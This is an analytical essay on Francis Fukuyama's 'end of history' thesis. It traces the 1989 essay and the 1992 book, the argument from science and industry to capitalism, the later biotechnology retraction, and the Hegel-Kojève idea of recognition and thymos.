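# Fukuyama's "End of History" and the Expectation That Liberal Democracy Would Spread

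## What Fukuyama claimed in 1989 and 1992

The "end of history" is the thesis that liberal democracy may be the last form of government that people will find worth striving for. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it in a magazine essay, *The End of History?* (1989), and expanded it into a book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). By liberal democracy he meant a government that citizens choose in regular, secret-ballot, multi-party elections with universal suffrage, and that cannot legally override certain individual rights. He claimed that the long argument over how people should organise their societies had probably ended, and that most countries would eventually adopt liberal democracy, though he did not claim that wars and coups would cease.

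In a 2026 interview in Prospect, Fukuyama complained about readers who "never read beyond my title". The title is a poor guide to the essay, but the essay itself is not entirely consistent. Fukuyama put cautious sentences next to quite reckless ones, so readers can come away with a modest thesis or a bold one, depending on which sentences they remember.

### From lecture to book

In February 1989 Fukuyama was thirty-six and an analyst of Soviet foreign policy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Nathan Tarcov and Allan Bloom, two professors at the University of Chicago, had invited him to lecture at their centre for the study of democracy. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev had promised the United Nations that Moscow would stop interfering in the communist states of Eastern Europe (Menand 2018, *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History*). RAND issued the lecture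 that February as paper P-7532, *Have We Reached the End of History?* (1989).

Owen Harries, who edited *The National Interest*, a Washington foreign-policy journal with a circulation of six thousand, offered to publish Fukuyama's essay. By the time it came out in the summer, Fukuyama had left RAND to become deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff. The first page carried a note that his opinions were not those of the government. The *Washington Post* ran an adaptation on 30 July.

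The February text and the summer essay match almost word for word, and most of the changes reflect recent events. In February Fukuyama wrote that the Soviet Communist Party had neither democratised internally nor shared power with anyone. In the summer essay he wrote that it had "only begun" to do both. He also added a clause on the student protests in Beijing that followed the death of Hu Yaobang, a former party leader, in April. He did not mention the massacre around Tiananmen Square in June, and Menand supposes that the piece was already in production. The Berlin Wall opened in November, some months after the essay was published.

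The book came out three years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Erwin Glikes, a publisher at the Free Press, had offered Fukuyama $600,000 to write it. Stanford University, where Fukuyama now works, counts more than twenty foreign editions. The book was not a restatement of the article, as Fukuyama told readers in the introduction. He had mostly argued in the article that liberal democracy had outlasted its competitors, and in the book he tried to explain why anyone should expect it to spread.

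### History, events and the year 1806

After 1989, people cited the fall of the Wall, the killings in Beijing and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as evidence that history had not ended. Fukuyama replied that he had meant History with a capital H, the development of humanity's basic political principles, seen as one connected process that includes the experience of all peoples. He had never meant the occurrence of events, "even large and grave events". In an interview for Education Week's *The End Of History?* (1989), he suggested that readers substitute "end of ideological evolution" for "end of history".

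In Fukuyama's usage, a massacre is an event, and it would be part of History only if the people who ordered it stood for a principle of government that people elsewhere might come to see as an improvement on liberal democracy. Because of this distinction, events in the news don't by themselves refute the thesis, but the thesis is also of little use for predicting them.

Fukuyama openly borrowed the idea from the German philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel. On Fukuyama's account, Hegel thought that societies develop through "contradictions", defects that a society cannot repair without giving up the principle on which it rests. The society eventually breaks down because of the defect, and its successor solves that problem but usually introduces a new one. Fukuyama's example is the Roman Empire, which established that all men were equal before the law but did not recognise their rights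 or inner dignity. A notion of equality that included these came only with the Judeo-Christian tradition. The process would end if a society appeared whose principles contained no such defect.

Hegel believed that History had ended in October 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussian monarchy at the Battle of Jena. He saw the battle as the victory of the French Revolution's principles of liberty and equality. He thought the most advanced countries had discovered and begun to apply the right principles, and that no one would find better ones. He did not mean that liberal states now governed the world. As Fukuyama notes, their victory was not certain even in Hegel's own part of Germany. Karl Marx later agreed that History would have an end, but he argued that it would be communism, because the liberal state left the conflict between capital and labour unresolved. The failure of communism therefore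 meant much more to Fukuyama than the failure of one more empire, because it removed the best-known reason for thinking that Hegel had declared the end of History too early.

Fukuyama relied on an interpretation of Hegel that was largely the work of Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who ran a seminar in Paris for six years from 1933. Kojève taught a single book, Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, and insisted that Hegel had been essentially right about 1806. After Jena, reformers still had to abolish slavery and win the vote for workers, women and racial minorities, and two world wars were still to come. Kojève regarded all of this as the extension of principles people already had, either to new countries or more thoroughly within the old ones. He called the wars and revolutions an "alignment of the provinces". Fukuyama still explains Kojève in much the same way. In a passage of his 2026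 memoir that appears in Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026), he writes that progress in history "is neither uniform nor linear".

Kojève called the final form of society the "universal homogeneous state". It is universal because it gives everyone the same standing, and homogeneous because it ends the division between masters and slaves. Fukuyama called it liberal because its laws protect everyone's right to freedom, and democratic because it needs the consent of the people it governs. Kojève thought that the countries of postwar Western Europe, with their Common Market, had more or less achieved it. Fukuyama summarized it as liberal democracy in politics together with "easy access to VCRs and stereos" in the economy.

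Kojève gave up teaching after the war, saying that philosophers had no work left to do, and became a trade official who helped build the European Economic Community. It is hard to know how seriously he took himself, and Fukuyama admits in the book that the layers of irony make Kojève's real intention difficult to determine. Fukuyama also makes a large concession in a footnote to the essay, where he mentions that Kojève changed his mind late in life after looking at Japan. Its culture of purely formal arts persuaded Kojève that the universal homogeneous state had not won and that history had perhaps not ended.

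Bloom was a direct link between Kojève's Paris seminar and Fukuyama's article in a Washington policy journal. He met Kojève in 1953, studied with him, and arranged for the English edition of the Hegel lectures in 1969. A year later he was teaching Greek philosophy to freshmen at Cornell, including Fukuyama.

To the extent that the essay predicts the spread of liberal democracy, it depends on a belief held by Hegel and Kojève that ideas tend to remake the world in their own image. Even if liberal democracy has no rival left as an idea, it does not follow that more countries will adopt it unless ideas have this effect. Fukuyama relied on this premise when he wrote that there were "powerful reasons" to expect the liberal ideal to govern the material world in the long run. But he left it undefended, saying a few pages later that he had "neither the space nor, frankly, the ability" to defend Hegel's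 idealism in depth.

### What he predicted in the essay, and what he did not

Fukuyama hedged the essay's most famous sentence, writing that "what we may be witnessing" is the end point of mankind's ideological evolution and the universalisation of Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He immediately added that the victory had taken place mainly in the realm of ideas and was "as yet incomplete" in the real world. He gave no date for its completion. He also wrote that the end of history did not require all societies to become successful liberal ones, only that they drop the pretence of representing "different and higher forms of human society".

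Despite what his title might suggest, Fukuyama wrote that neither Russia nor China was likely to join the West as a liberal society "any time in the foreseeable future". He doubted that Gorbachev's reforms would soon make the Soviet Union liberal or democratic. He thought the country could either follow the path Western Europe had taken after 1945 or "realize its own uniqueness and remain stuck in history". He noticed that Russian ultranationalists, unlike the remaining Marxist-Leninists, passionately believed in their cause, and he suspected that fascism was not finished there.

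That has held up well, unlike his remarks on Russian foreign policy. He called the assumption that Russia without communism would pick up where the czars had left off "curious", and he thought Hitler's defeat had thoroughly discredited territorial conquest of any kind. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. His thesis about ideas can still be defended, since conquest is not a new principle of government, but his forecast of Russia's conduct was wrong.

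Fukuyama estimated that the market accounted for no more than a fifth of China's economy, and he noted that the Communist Party had "given no hint of wanting to devolve power". Yet more than 20,000 Chinese students, nearly all of them children of the elite, were studying in the United States and other Western countries. He found it hard to believe that they would come home to run the country and be content for it to be the only one in Asia unaffected by the democratic trend. The student demonstrations, he wrote, were only the start of what would "inevitably be mounting pressure" for political change. He applied "inevitably" to the pressure, not to its result. He thought China's political future mattered less for History than the fact that China could no longer inspire illiberal movements abroad, from guerrillas in the jungle to students in Paris. He added that in its foreign policy the new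 China looked far more like de Gaulle's France than like Germany before the First World War.

Fukuyama expected plenty of violence. The world would divide into states still in history and states past it, and those still in history could fight one another or attack the others. Most of the Third World, he wrote, remained "very much mired in history". Ethnic and nationalist violence would stay high and might rise, even in places like Northern Ireland, and terrorism and wars of national liberation would continue. He did think large-scale war between large states was passing. He also called it impossible to rule out new ideologies or defects in liberal society that no one had yet noticed. He ended gloomily, describing the boredom of life without great causes, a subject he would take up at length in the book's pages on the "last man".

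A few of Fukuyama's sentences are much stronger than the rest. He wrote that political liberalism was following economic liberalism in Asia "with seeming inevitability", and that the successful grafting of liberal institutions onto Japanese traditions "guarantees their survival in the long run". These sentences go beyond reporting on the state of ideological debate, and they help explain why intelligent readers came away with the bolder version of his thesis. Charles Powell, an adviser to Margaret Thatcher, recommended the essay to her in September 1989 in a note headed *Francis Fukuyama: The End of History?* (1989). He told her that on Fukuyama's view the whole world was moving "more or less rapidly" to adopt liberal democratic ideas. Fukuyama had written nothing about speed, and had said that the two largest communist countries would not adopt these ideas soon.

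That autumn Earl Bell, a Chicago history teacher interviewing Fukuyama for Education Week, asked him what would count against the thesis. Fukuyama said he would have to admit he was wrong if there were a real return to the Soviet system of Leonid Brezhnev's day, in which old-line Stalinists came back, imposed discipline "and somehow got people to believe them". Repression alone would not be enough. When Bell raised Tiananmen, Fukuyama replied that the events in China supported him. He said he had never denied that elderly party leaders could shoot students, and he was struck that so large a democratic movement had appeared at all. This is consistent with everything he had written about History and events. It also makes the test lopsided, because he counted a protest as evidence for the thesis without counting its suppression as evidence against it.

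### The question of the 1992 book

The 1989 essay defined liberal democracy only loosely, which made it hard to tell which countries had it. In the 1992 book, Fukuyama defined liberalism and democracy separately. He described political liberalism as a rule of law that recognises certain individual rights or freedoms from government control. He borrowed a list of three kinds from the British writer Lord Bryce: civil rights over one's person and property, religious rights of opinion and worship, and political rights, by which Bryce meant freedom from control in matters that do not plainly affect the whole community, including freedom of the press. Fukuyama left out rights to employment, housing or health care because he thought that achieving them might conflict with rights of property and free exchange. He counted a state as economically liberal if it accepted in principle the legitimacy of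 private property and enterprise, however large its public sector, so both the Scandinavian social democracies and Ronald Reagan's America qualified.

Fukuyama defined democracy as the universal right of citizens to a share of political power. He used a strictly formal test, under which a country is democratic if its people can choose their government through periodic, secret-ballot, multi-party elections with universal and equal adult suffrage. He knew that elites can manipulate such procedures, but he kept to them because Lenin had used the alternative, a standard of "substantive" democracy, as an excuse to close Russia's elected Constituent Assembly in the name of the people.

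A country can be liberal or democratic without being both. Eighteenth-century Britain protected a broad set of rights for a narrow elite and denied them to everyone else, so it was liberal without being particularly democratic. Fukuyama contrasted it with the Islamic Republic of Iran, which held elections he considered reasonably fair by Third World standards but did not guarantee freedom of speech, assembly or religion. The definition also excludes any country with a thriving market economy whose voters cannot remove the government. That exclusion matters because such countries pose the greatest difficulty for his argument.

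After defining his terms, Fukuyama asked whether it makes sense to speak of a directional History that will "eventually lead the greater part of humanity to liberal democracy", and he answered yes. This claim goes further than most of the essay because it covers most of humanity and concerns the governments people will live under, not only the ideas they will find persuasive. He was still describing a tendency, and he set no date and left room for exceptions.

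Fukuyama described directional history in two ways, which makes it less clear how much room his theory leaves for reversals. In one chapter he compared democracy's reverses to business cycles, which do not rule out long-term economic growth, and he thought it quite possible that Peru or the Philippines would relapse into dictatorship. Two chapters later he wrote that in a directional history no form of social organisation, "once superseded, is ever repeated by the same society". By that standard a single relapse would refute the theory. It seems fairer to hold him to the looser version, since he expected relapses himself. In 2026 he loosened it further, telling Prospect that the end of history might be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which generations with no memory of dictatorship experiment with illiberal government, learn how bad it is and return to liberal democracy.

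Fukuyama gave two reasons for thinking that history leads towards liberal democracy. The first, which he called the Mechanism, is that modern science, through military competition and the pursuit of economic growth, forces every society to modernise along similar lines and eventually adopt capitalism. The second is that people want others to recognise their worth, and only liberal democracy grants this recognition to everyone equally.

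## How science and industry are supposed to lead to capitalism

Fukuyama wanted the Mechanism to be a cause that constantly pushes every society in the same direction, whatever its religion or past. He chose modern natural science because nearly everyone agrees that it accumulates. Any physics undergraduate knows facts about nature that Isaac Newton did not, but nobody can show that Robert Rauschenberg was a better painter than Michelangelo. People can choose which branches of science to pursue and how to use the results, but "neither dictators nor parliaments can repeal the laws of nature". Europeans worked out the scientific method in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and after that anyone could use it.

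In most of the second part of his 1992 book, Fukuyama argues that science leads societies to capitalism, but in one chapter he explains why science does not by itself lead them to democracy.

The historian Thomas Kuhn had disputed that science accumulates, arguing that scientists replace one framework with another and don't simply add to a stock of truths. Fukuyama answered in a note that the Mechanism needs only theories that predict nature well enough for people to manipulate it, and that Newton's mechanics, though wrong near the speed of light, was good enough for steam locomotives and long-range guns. Times Higher Education's *A fight to the finish* raises a related difficulty, that the ranking of scientific achievements depends on whether one values explanation or control. Fukuyama in effect chooses control. That is reasonable, but it means that power over nature is what accumulates,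 and people can use that power under very different governments.

### Rifles, railways and offices

Science changes societies first through war. Zulu spears were no match for British rifles, and a state that wants to stay independent has to acquire its rivals' weapons. Fukuyama argued that it must then reorganize its society so it can produce them. It needs national taxes, a strong central authority and an educated elite, and it has to weaken the ties of region, religion and kinship that stand in the way. Once armies conscript whole populations, it must also at least make it possible for the poor to gain the vote.

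He called this defensive modernisation and gave many examples. After Napoleon landed in Egypt in 1798, its Ottoman governor built an army with European help that did well enough to threaten the sultan's hold on the Middle East. Sultan Mahmud II responded by massacring the Janissaries, his palace guard, in 1826, and by opening secular schools and strengthening the bureaucracy. Japan's lords opened the country under threat from American naval guns, and its new leaders replaced the samurai with a conscript army of peasants. Russia freed its serfs after losing the Crimean War. Fukuyama thought Gorbachev's first reforms were another example, because Soviet leaders feared losing an arms race that had come to depend on microelectronics.

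These cases are good evidence that war produces strong states, but much weaker evidence that it produces free ones. Fukuyama noted that Peter the Great's modernisation tightened the state's control over Russian peasants. He also allowed for luck, noting that Khomeini's Iran could denounce Western rationalism and still fly American fighter-bombers because it had oil to pay for them. His list also leaves out states that faced similar threats and stayed weak, which a proper test would include. In *After the "end of history"*, his 2006 afterword to a new edition of the book, Fukuyama admitted that many poor countries lacked a competent state, that growth could not start without one, and that his book had offered no theory of how such states arise.

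Science also works through the economy. At any given time it sets the limits of what an economy can produce, and those limits are the same for everyone who wants the goods. Railways and ports enlarge markets, and larger markets make specialised work profitable. Specialised work requires cities, workers who can move, and employers who hire for training instead of family connection. Fukuyama expected this to wear down tribes, clans and extended families, however satisfying they might be to live in, because more efficient organisations outcompete them. In the nineteenth century four out of five Americans were self-employed, and by the time he wrote only one in ten was.

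Fukuyama's most concrete example is Spain. General Franco won the civil war of the 1930s with the support of local landowners, who could mobilize masses of peasants who were personally loyal to them. Economic growth in the 1950s and 1960s drew many of those peasants into the cities and turned the rest into contract employees, so Fukuyama thought a would-be Franco of the 1990s would have no one to recruit.

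### Whether history can go backwards

If science gives history its direction, history can reverse direction only if people give science up or lose it, and Fukuyama considered both possibilities. He thought a country that renounced industry would become poor and agrarian, and its citizens would remember what they had lost and see that neighbouring countries still had it. Freezing technology at its present level would be only slightly more realistic, because someone would have to decide which inventions to allow, and people would quarrel more over inequality once the economy stopped growing.

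Even if a nuclear war destroyed the laboratories and libraries of every advanced country, survivors elsewhere would know that the scientific method existed and what it could do. Peaceful states that tried to control dangerous technologies would have to take them up again as soon as a less scrupulous neighbour did. Fukuyama concluded that history could be truly cyclical only if a civilisation could vanish without leaving any mark on its successors, and that science has made this all but impossible short of human extinction.

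This argument is persuasive about technology, but it shows only that scientific knowledge would survive. Fukuyama went on to conclude that the "economic, social, and political consequences" of science are not reversible "in any fundamental sense" either. A country can keep all its scientific knowledge while it replaces an elected government with a junta, and it can later change back. Because Fukuyama reserved the word "cyclical" for histories that involve total forgetting, this alternation doesn't count as a cycle, even though a person worried about democracy would want to know about it.

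Fukuyama's own book also describes an economic reversal. Argentina's income per head was comparable to Switzerland's in 1913, but less than a sixth of it by about 1990. Fukuyama called this a decline "from development back into underdevelopment" and blamed bad policy. Argentina declined without losing any scientific knowledge. So his argument implies that humanity is unlikely to lose industrial technology, but not that any particular country will stay rich, let alone keep its constitution.

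### Why planners could make steel but not software

Stalin's Soviet Union was an obvious problem for the Mechanism. Between 1928 and the late 1930s, the country changed from a peasant society into an industrial power with a strong central state and a fairly well-educated population, but it allowed neither markets nor political freedom. To argue that industry leads to capitalism, Fukuyama also needed the premise that industrialisation never finishes. The leading economies had moved on from coal and steel to information, services and constant invention. He cited the sociologist Daniel Bell's estimate that the time between discovering a technology and recognising its commercial use fell from thirty years in 1880–1919 to nine in 1945–1967.

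Planners could not keep up with an economy like that. A single aircraft can have hundreds of thousands of parts. The Soviet state committee on prices reviewed about 200,000 prices a year, or three or four a day for each official, and these were only 42 percent of the pricing decisions Soviet officials made. Without prices set by competition, managers could not tell whether an investment was worth making. Planning also kept countries out of world trade, so East Germany, with seventeen million people, tried to make nearly everything itself and made much of it badly. The Soviet state could pamper its nuclear physicists but had little left for its television designers, and Soviet television sets sometimes exploded.

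Fukuyama admitted that all this took a long time to matter. The French sociologist Raymond Aron had predicted that complex technology would strengthen managers at the expense of ideologues, and Fukuyama thought he was right. But the experts stayed docile for a generation or more. Stalin put the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in a prison camp, where Tupolev designed one of his best planes. The prediction therefore gives the direction of change but not its timing. It is also conditional. Fukuyama called markets a "virtual inevitability" for industrial economies that hope to become post-industrial, but a regime can choose stagnation if it is willing to give up wealth and, eventually, military security.

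Poor countries were a separate problem for Fukuyama's argument, because an economy of coal and steel would have been a great advance for them. Many Latin American intellectuals also believed that world trade itself kept poor countries poor, a view called dependency theory that grew out of the work of the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch. In response, Fukuyama pointed to East Asia. Taiwan and mainland China had similar living standards in 1949, but forty years later Taiwan's output per head was $7,500 and the mainland's was roughly $350. North and South Korea had equal output per head in 1960, but by 1989 the South's was more than four times the North's. Fukuyama argued that Latin America had never really tried capitalism. When the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto had his institute apply to set up a fictitious factory in Lima, the process took 289 days and two bribes, and cost a total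 of thirty-two times the monthly minimum wage.

The Chinese and Korean comparisons are unusually good evidence, since each pair shared a culture and began at about the same level. They are strong evidence against central planning but less clear evidence for free markets, because the governments of Taiwan and South Korea intervened a great deal. Fukuyama replied that the most successful Asian industries tended to be the ones most open to competition, but one chapter later he praised Taiwan's planners for shifting investment from textiles to electronics. The two passages are consistent only if "capitalism" means competition and market prices with plenty of room for state intervention, which seems to be how he used the word.

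Fukuyama added a large qualification, that science pushes a society towards capitalism only as far as its people can tell what is good for them economically. This makes the theory harder to refute than it should be. If a government rejects markets for fifty years, defenders of the theory can always say it was mistaken about what was good for its people instead of accepting it as a counterexample.

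### Three routes from wealth to democracy

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset found a strong correlation between economic development and stable democracy. Fukuyama accepted this finding. He explained the main exception, the oil states of the Middle East, by saying that they had bought modern goods without going through the social changes that come with producing them. He then considered three explanations for the correlation.

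The American sociologist Talcott Parsons had argued that complex societies need democracy to function. Industry creates new groups with competing interests, such as skilled workers, managers, officials and immigrants, and the market cannot settle all their disputes. Someone has to decide how much pollution a factory may emit or where a road should go. The losers will cooperate only if they think the procedure is legitimate, so they need a say in it. Fukuyama thought environmental policy supported Parsons's argument, because democracies responded faster to pollution than communist states did, since residents and watchdog groups could complain.

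He objected that democracy handles conflicts well when they are mostly economic and people already agree on the basic rules, but is bad at disputes over nationality, since a territory cannot belong wholly to both Armenians and Azerbaijanis. The United States failed to settle the question of slavery democratically. Democracy also struggles where a few families own most of the land. In the Philippines, Corazon Aquino replaced the dictator Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, but landowners controlled much of the legislature and blocked serious land reform. In Peru, where seven hundred owners had held half the land, a military government broke up their estates after 1968. Peru supports Fukuyama's point that a dictatorship can sometimes create the social equality that democracy needs better than an elected government can, although the officers also left behind a bloated state sector.

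Other scholars explained democracy as a truce. Dictatorships decay once their founders die, and the successors fight among themselves. When soldiers, party bosses or industrialists have exhausted or blocked one another, they may accept elections as everyone's second choice. Fukuyama agreed that some transitions happened this way, but he doubted that the results would last, because a faction that regained dominance would have no reason to keep the bargain. He may have dismissed this explanation too quickly. A truce can last a long time if no side becomes strong enough to break it, and people can grow attached to institutions their leaders adopted reluctantly. Still, Fukuyama needed a reason to expect democracy everywhere, and this explanation doesn't provide one.

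Fukuyama thought the argument from the middle class was the strongest. Industry needs educated workers, so even dictators have to build schools and universities. Educated people are less inclined to obey authority blindly. City professionals, he remarked, rarely join death squads just because a man in uniform tells them to. Educated people also acquire a sense of their own dignity, which they expect the state to respect.

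An education in engineering includes no argument for elections. A Taiwanese student may come home from California with a degree and a belief in democracy, but only the degree is useful in Taiwan's factories. In earlier decades, young people who studied in the West came home just as often convinced that the future belonged to communism or fascism. Here Fukuyama noticeably retreated from his 1989 essay, in which he had counted on China's foreign-educated elite to want political change. In 1992 he concluded that educated people in rich countries do mostly prefer democracy, but that industrialisation does not explain why. He wrote that none of the three explanations could establish "a necessary causal connection".

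### The case for growth without votes

Fukuyama also argued that a government interested only in growth would do best to avoid democracy. The "truly winning combination" appeared to be a market economy under an authoritarian state, which he called market-oriented authoritarianism. Imperial Germany and Meiji Japan had grown quickly this way, as had Brazil after its 1964 coup and Chile under Augusto Pinochet.

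Fukuyama's main statistic came from the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Jorge Domínguez. Between 1961 and 1968, a group of developing democracies that included India, Ceylon, the Philippines, Chile and Costa Rica grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year. Growth averaged 5.2 percent in a group of seven conservative authoritarian states: Spain, Portugal, Iran, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Pakistan. An economy doubles in about thirty-three years at the lower rate and about fourteen at the higher.

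That is a big gap, but the comparison is crude. It covers a handful of countries over eight years and doesn't account for their starting points or trading partners. It also compares democracies only with conservative authoritarian states, leaving out every left-wing dictatorship. The figures show that a country could grow fast without elections, but not that the lack of elections caused the growth.

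Fukuyama's explanation drew on the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Voters may like free markets in principle, but they also want protection for their own industries and more spending than taxes will cover. Fukuyama cited the American budget deficits of the 1980s as an example. An authoritarian government can ignore these demands. South Korea banned strikes and held down wages in the 1960s, and when it became democratic in 1987, a wave of strikes pushed up labour costs. Taiwan's planners could let the textile industry shrink because no legislature would rescue it. Fukuyama paid little attention to what happens when an unaccountable government chooses a bad policy, although his own chapters on Latin America include several that did.

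So the Mechanism leads "equally well to a bureaucratic-authoritarian future as to a liberal one". In the book's introduction, Fukuyama wrote that science brings people to the gates of the Promised Land of liberal democracy but does not take them through. He also pointed out that the Americans and the French had their democratic revolutions before their countries industrialised. By his account, industrialisation helps democracy but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

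By 1992 Spain, Portugal and South Korea had all moved from authoritarian rule to democracy, and Taiwan was moving the same way. Their citizens did not want to keep authoritarian government, even though combining it with a market economy had brought growth. This complicates the economic case for authoritarian rule, and Fukuyama uses it in the next part of his argument.

Fukuyama later relied more on economics. In the 2006 afterword, he wrote that once a country passes about $6,000 in income per head, it is likely to have a property-owning middle class, a complex civil society and better schools, all of which tend to raise the demand for democracy. He had found much the same middle-class argument incomplete in 1992, but he now offered it as a tendency and called his view of history "only weakly deterministic". Similarly, *Democracy versus Culture* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of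 a talk he gave in San Francisco, describes the link from science to economic progress as "direct and reliable" and the link from progress to democracy as less so.

### The correction about biotechnology

Fukuyama's one large retraction concerned science. In 1999, ten years after his original essay, he wrote in "Second Thoughts" (*The National Interest*) that the "true weakness" of his thesis was that History cannot end "as long as modern natural science has no end" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*). He expected biotechnology to make it possible, within a few generations, to create a new type of human being. Claremont Review of Books' *natural right and biotechnology* reports that he considered this the one objection to his original article that he could not answer. He did not think that Russia's stalled reforms or the Asian financial crisis had damaged his thesis.

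The objection is serious because the thesis relies so much on human nature staying the same. In 1992 Fukuyama argued that a society can look peaceful because it satisfies people or because its police are efficient, and that nobody can tell which without a settled idea of what human beings need. He also used human nature to explain why communism failed. Presenting *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), his book on the subject, at the Carnegie Council in New York, he said that people care most for their relatives and friends and much less for distant strangers, so a state that abolishes private property and subordinates the family is fighting its own citizens. Communist revolutionaries had only crude tools, such as labour camps, but a future government that could alter its citizens might succeed where they failed. In a 1999 article for The Independent he wrote that human history would then be over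 "because we shall have abolished human beings as such", and a post-human history would begin.

In the 2002 talk Fukuyama was more specific about the dangers, most of which did not involve a tyrant. Parents and teachers were already giving Ritalin to restless children who might have managed without it, which he described as something close to social control. Much longer lives could slow political change, because people tend to form their opinions by thirty and keep them. He worried most about genetic enhancement. Thomas Jefferson had written that nature does not produce some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. If rich parents could buy genetic advantages for their children, this might stop being true, and the case for equal rights would lose what Fukuyama saw as its factual basis.

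The talk also weakens the Mechanism for a reason unrelated to genes. In 1992 Fukuyama had treated science as a single force pushing in one direction, but now he said that whether technical advances improve political conditions "depends on the technology". He believed that information technology had helped democracy by spreading power and information. *Our Posthuman Future* (Cromartie, 2002) quotes the preface to his book, where he called it "quite conducive to the spread of liberal democracy". But if computers helped democracy and the next set of inventions may harm it, then some of democracy's success in the late twentieth century depended on which inventions happened to arrive.

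*The National Interest* printed replies alongside the 1999 essay. The biologist E. O. Wilson doubted that genetic intervention would go so far, and expected moral objections to confine it to therapy and minor enhancement. Robin Fox, a social theorist at Rutgers University, objected that the theory covered a few thousand years and ignored the millions that came before. Fukuyama had already conceded in 1992 that the Mechanism could make sense of only the last four hundred years or so, an even shorter period. Another contributor to the magazine's *Responses to Fukuyama* argued that without an end to history we could never know whether we were moving forward or back. That makes endless science a problem for the idea of progress, because science can keep adding to human power without supplying any standard for judging the result.

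In 2002 Fukuyama predicted that within ten to fifteen years many new drugs would appear that could raise intelligence, improve memory or let people go without sleep. It was one of the few forecasts he dated, and no drug that raises intelligence appeared in that time. By 2006 he said he had "nothing useful to say about the likelihood" of such futures. He proposed that governments regulate biotechnology, allowing treatments for disease and forbidding attempts to redesign people. Whether History stays ended would then depend partly on what legislators permit, which cannot be predicted from the Mechanism.

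## How the demand for recognition is supposed to lead to democracy

Fukuyama argued in the third part of his book that economics alone cannot explain why Spaniards, South Koreans and Taiwanese wanted free elections when their economies were already growing. If people had only appetites and the intelligence to satisfy them, they would have been content under Franco's technocrats or the South Korean generals. He thought they also wanted their rulers to treat them as adults of some worth, and he called this desire for recognition the "missing link between liberal economics and liberal politics".

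### The third part of the soul

Fukuyama took the psychology from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates divides the soul into desire, reason and a third part called thymos, or "spiritedness". Socrates argues for the third part with a story about Leontius, who notices corpses near the public executioner. Leontius wants to look and is disgusted with himself. He covers his face for a while, then runs up to the bodies and curses his own eyes. If this were only a contest between two desires, the stronger would have won and he would have had no reason to be angry. On Fukuyama's reading, Leontius is angry because he thought he was better than that. Thymos is the part of the soul that sets a value on oneself. People feel anger when others rate them below that value, shame when they fall short of it, and pride when others rate them correctly.

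Fukuyama takes his modern example from the Czech dissident Václav Havel. A greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the World, Unite!" among his onions and carrots. He doesn't care about the slogan, and everyone knows he displays it to stay out of trouble. But he would be ashamed to display a sign saying "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", even though it would be more honest. Havel concluded that even people who have accepted a dictatorship keep some sense of dignity.

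Fukuyama thought that anger over dignity helped bring down communism. East Germans had put up with a low standard of living and no political freedom for decades, but television pictures of the home of their leader, Erich Honecker, finally toppled the ruling party. The house was about as grand as that of a well-to-do citizen of Hamburg. In Prague, crowds gathered after a false rumour that the security police had killed a student. The students in Beijing in 1989 belonged to a privileged elite, and they grew angrier as party leaders refused to meet them.

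Fukuyama's examples are useful because self-interest explains protest badly. Anyone who cares only about his own comfort will stay at home and let others face the soldiers. But Fukuyama chose cases in which people rose up, and most of them also had economic complaints. He says in a note that the Romanian revolution, which began with protests over a jailed priest, may not have been entirely spontaneous, because there was evidence of advance planning by the military. He also admits it was unclear whether all the Beijing students wanted representative democracy, though they did want the government to take them seriously.

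Thymos can also make people want to dominate others. Fukuyama used the term isothymia for the desire to be recognised as an equal, and he coined megalothymia for the desire to be recognised as superior. A tyrant who enslaves a neighbouring people has megalothymia, but so does a pianist who wants to be known as the foremost interpreter of Beethoven.

### Masters and slaves

Fukuyama turned this psychology into a theory of history by using Hegel's story of the master and the slave, as Kojève had taught it. Two "first men" meet at the beginning of history, and each wants the other to recognise him as a human being. They fight to the death for prestige alone, which shows that they are free of their instincts, since an animal will also risk its life for its young or its territory. If either man dies, neither gets the recognition he fought for. Otherwise, one of them gives in to fear and becomes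 the other's slave.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had described much the same fight, but he sided with the fighter who gave in out of fear. He thought vanity caused most of the misery in the world, and that sensible people would give it up in return for safety. In Fukuyama's view, liberals in the tradition of Hobbes and John Locke tried to persuade the would-be master to live like a slave, in a society with no masters. Hegel found something admirable in the master's willingness to die, and wanted a society that preserved it.

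The master's victory disappoints him because he wanted recognition from someone whose opinion he respected, and he gets it from a man he despises for giving in. Fukuyama compares him to Stalin listening to a crowd that has to cheer or be killed, which must be less satisfying than the respect that free citizens gave Abraham Lincoln. The master also stops developing, because his slave does his work and he can only consume or fight other masters for another province.

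The slave has no recognition, and he has to work. At first he works because he is afraid of punishment, but in time he acquires self-discipline and begins to work from a sense of duty. He makes tools, then tools for making tools, and discovers that he can remake nature according to his own ideas. Fukuyama credits modern science to slaves, since masters had no need of it. The slave also has to think about freedom, because he doesn't have it. He first invents philosophies that reconcile him to his condition, such as Stoicism. Christianity is the most important of these "slave ideologies", because it teaches that all people are equal in their capacity for moral choice, but it postpones their freedom to the next world. In the French Revolution the former slaves risked their lives to be free during their lifetimes.

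Equality is supposed to end the process because it removes both complaints. Each citizen is recognized by people whose judgement he has reason to respect, and nobody has to go without recognition so that others can have it.

Specialists can object that this is Kojève's Hegel and not Hegel's own. Fukuyama conceded that Kojève may have made the struggle for recognition more central than Hegel did. He said that by "Hegel" he meant "a new, synthetic philosopher named Hegel-Kojeve", and he hoped that his arguments would "stand on their own". The distinction matters to Fukuyama's thesis. Hegel rejected the idea of a permanent human nature, but Fukuyama needs thymos to be permanent if it is to be the standard by which people judge governments. Hegel also thought that states would need to keep fighting occasional wars to stop their citizens from becoming selfish, whereas Kojève expected wars to end.

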